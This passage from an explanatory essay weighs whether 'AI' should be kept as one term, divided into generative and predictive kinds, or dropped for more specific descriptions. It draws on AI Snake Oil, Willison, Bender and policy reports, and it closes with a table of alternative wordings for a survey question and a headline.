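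In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask readers to imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for cars, buses, bicycles and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment, and nobody notices that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, customers call their dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive. Fraudsters do well because buyers don't know what to believe about vehicles.

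Narayanan and Kapoor think "AI" causes the same confusion. ChatGPT and a bank's software for assessing loans differ in how they work, who uses them, what for, and how they fail. So they separate generative AI from predictive AI. They trust predictive AI less, writing that it "often does not work at all". They call generative products immature and prone to misuse but are cautiously optimistic about them in the long run.

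They use "predictive AI" only for systems that predict what will happen to people. One such system estimated that an 85-year-old American patient would be ready to leave care in 17 days. Her insurer stopped paying for her care after the 17 days, although she was still in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help.

They doubt that better programming will solve the problem. Three defendants with the same age, criminal record and family history could receive the same risk score even though one is deeply remorseful, another was arrested by mistake, and the third plans to complete the crime. Unlike the weather, people also change their behaviour in response to predictions. One proposed system would have given priority for kidney transplants to the patients likely to live longest afterwards. Since younger patients usually live longer, people with kidney disease would have had less reason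 to protect their kidneys. Its developers noticed this and abandoned the idea.

Commentators outside the field now make the same complaint. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, an article about the technology industry, repeats the vehicle comparison. PC Gamer's *We need a better name for AI* objects that the word covers chatbots, generated images and the behaviour of video game characters. Salomons's (2026) blog post *definition* quotes Jon Lovett, a host of the political podcast *Pod Save America*, as saying that putting "disparate technologies under the one idea of AI" makes an honest conversation harder.

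It is easier to agree that the single word "AI" is too broad than to agree on how to divide it. Nearly all the climate claims that Joshi studied were about "traditional" AI, which includes predictive models. A reader of Joshi might conclude that predictive AI is the useful kind, while a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor might conclude that it is the kind to avoid. Both conclusions could be right for the systems each work covers, since a wind forecast has little in common with a prediction about a defendant. But the phrase "predictive AI" would mislead anyone who moved from one work to the other.

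Lawmakers might need a finer division. Williams and Winters (2025) wrote *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* for two US advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America. They point out that nobody applies the same rules to children's bicycles and commercial airplanes, and they list three families of systems: generative AI, automated decision or recommendation systems, and biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. The list isn't meant to be complete, but it shows how hard it is to sort these systems. Software that sets individual prices appears under both generative AI and automated decisions, and weather models don't appear at all.

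Mixed systems, such as Google's flash-flood warnings, cause the same problem for any simple division. Systems on the same side of a line can also deserve different judgements. Wood and colleagues compare two document tools used by armed forces. They have few concerns about the US military's GAMECHANGER, which uses a large language model mainly to find relevant passages in its collection of policies. They worry much more about Germany's iFinder, which also searches documents but adds a chatbot that writes text, because a plausible summary can change a legal term without anyone noticing. The label "generative AI" would describe the technology behind both tools but hide the important difference between finding text and writing it.

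Dividing the word can also make one category look safe. Someone who learned to be wary only of chatbots would have been unprepared for the Dutch benefits model.

The trouble in Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary world comes from the lack of words narrower than "vehicle", so the comparison doesn't support abolishing the general word. English speakers have "bicycle" and "rocket", but they also keep "vehicle" for matters such as parking and road tax.

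### Keeping it

The software developer Simon Willison (2024) defends the word on practical grounds in *It’s OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, writing, "We need an agreed term for this class of technology". He had tried to say "large language models" instead, but most people didn't know the phrase, so he had to explain it at the start of every article. The phrase was also becoming less accurate as the models began to handle images and sound.

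Many readers objected, and two days later he published a correction, *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*. He apologised for calling their arguments unhelpful and accepted that there are good reasons to dislike the term. He kept using it as a personal choice, because he would rather spend his time explaining what AI can do than persuading people to rename it.

Willison was writing mainly about language models, so his experience doesn't show that chatbots and weather models should share a name. A better reason for a shared name is that they use some of the same techniques. ECMWF's AIFS is built around a transformer, as chatbots are, and GenCast uses the same method as many image generators. Bender goes too far when she claims in her newsletter that statistical models of the weather "really have nothing in common" with large language models, and she concedes in her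 longer article that some of the systems use similar components. Google develops both Gemini and GraphCast, and companies train both kinds of system on the same types of chip. A shortage of those chips or a new way to train neural networks could affect both.

General-purpose models are also taking over specialised work. Gemini extracted flood records from newspapers, and Claude can help with mathematical proofs. If journalists had separate words for a translation program, a mathematics program and a chatbot, they would have to decide which to use for a system that does all three jobs.

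Tightening the definition also has drawbacks. *The “Artificial Intelligence” Name is Doing Just Fine, Thank You* (Davies, 2017) considers a researcher's suggestion that AI should mean doing things that take people effort to learn. That would exclude vision, movement and language use, which people pick up without effort but AI researchers have worked on for decades.

Still, a shared origin is no reason to judge every kind of AI the same way. Wood and colleagues quote the military analyst Paul Scharre, who calls AI a "general-purpose enabling technology, like electricity". The comparison supports defenders of the single word, since "electricity" is a useful word. But pollsters don't ask whether electricity has more benefits than drawbacks, because the answer depends on whether someone means a hospital ventilator or an electric chair. Appleton makes a similar comparison with "cancer", one name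 for a group of diseases with different outlooks and treatments. A health ministry can sensibly budget for cancer research, but a doctor has to know which cancer a patient has before treating it.

A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group, an academic mailing list, suggests a compromise in which "AI" would name only the research field and people would call its products "AI systems". The contributor points out that nobody calls a human being or an animal "a Natural Intelligence". The plural would discourage people from imagining a single agent, but it wouldn't tell them whether a particular system is a chatbot or a storm model.

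### What the sides disagree about

Some of this disagreement is about facts, including whether precise wording changes opinions. The experiments on news headlines suggest that a short explanation can change them, but participants answered soon after reading it. Nobody has tested the effect of a newspaper changing its vocabulary for a year. A newspaper could do this by randomly assigning subscribers to get articles that either say "AI" or name the system, and later asking both groups what they think of a new flood model.

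It is also unclear whether people would adopt the new words. Willison's experience with "large language model" is discouraging, and few of Pew's respondents named that term or "generative AI" first, while many more named chatbots. The public already uses some narrower words than "AI", such as "chatbot", "weather forecast" and "face recognition". People seem more willing to adopt names for things they use than names for techniques.

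Other disagreements are about what words are for, and no experiment could settle them. Tucker wants readers to see which companies hold power over them, so naming Amazon would be worthwhile even if it changed no one's opinion of face recognition. Williams and Winters want legislators to pass rules against specific harms, and they complain that when everything is "AI", each bill becomes a referendum on technological progress. A weather service wants people to act on its warnings, so if it found that "machine learning" made people trust a forecast more, it would have a reason to use the phrase, while Tucker would still avoid it.

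Replacing "AI" with more exact terms also can't settle arguments that aren't mainly about technology. In notes for critics of AI, published on Critical EdTech in October 2026, the education researcher Neil Selwyn recommends that critics be specific about which AI they mean. But if a racist police force uses AI in a racist way, he writes, people need to discuss the policing rather than the accuracy of the algorithm.

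### One question and one headline

The table shows how a survey question and a headline would read under each proposal. The question is a shortened form of Pew's question about AI in daily life, and the headline is for the story about hearing aids.

| Proposal | Survey question | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Are you more excited or more concerned about the increased use of AI in daily life? | Professor uses AI to improve hearing aids |
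| Divide | Are you more excited or more concerned about generative AI, such as chatbots? And about predictive AI, such as systems that forecast storms or assess loan applications? | Professor uses predictive AI to improve hearing aids |
| Drop | Are you more excited or more concerned about weather services using programs fitted to past weather to forecast storms? | Professor uses wearers' feedback to adjust hearing aids |

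Keeping the question lets Pew compare the answers with those it has collected since 2021, but nobody knows what each person was picturing.

The divided version would show whether people feel differently about chatbots. However, its second half covers both storm forecasts and automated lending, so someone who likes one but objects to the other couldn't give a clear answer. The last version avoids that problem. Its answers would be useful to a weather service, but a pollster would need dozens of similar questions to cover daily life and couldn't easily combine the results into a single trend.

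Business surveys involve the same choice. Steinbrueck, in *Talking about ‘AI’*, argues that asking which German companies already use AI is of little value unless the survey distinguishes between technologies and respondents can too. A company that filters its email for spam and one that has replaced its call centre with a chatbot could both answer yes.

The headline is easier to improve. Bender infers from the article that the professor's team models sounds, volume settings and users' reactions to work out what suits each wearer. The headline without "AI" is only one word longer than the original and tells readers more. Precise wording can be short if it describes what people do with a system and explains the technique later.

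"Predictive AI" would at least rule out a chatbot, but readers of *AI Snake Oil* might associate it with refused insurance payments and unreliable risk scores. The headline that drops the word doesn't reveal that a computer model is involved, so a wearer who objects to AI, or worries about where recordings of their conversations go, might feel that the university had hidden something. The writer could prevent this by describing the model and its data in the first paragraph.
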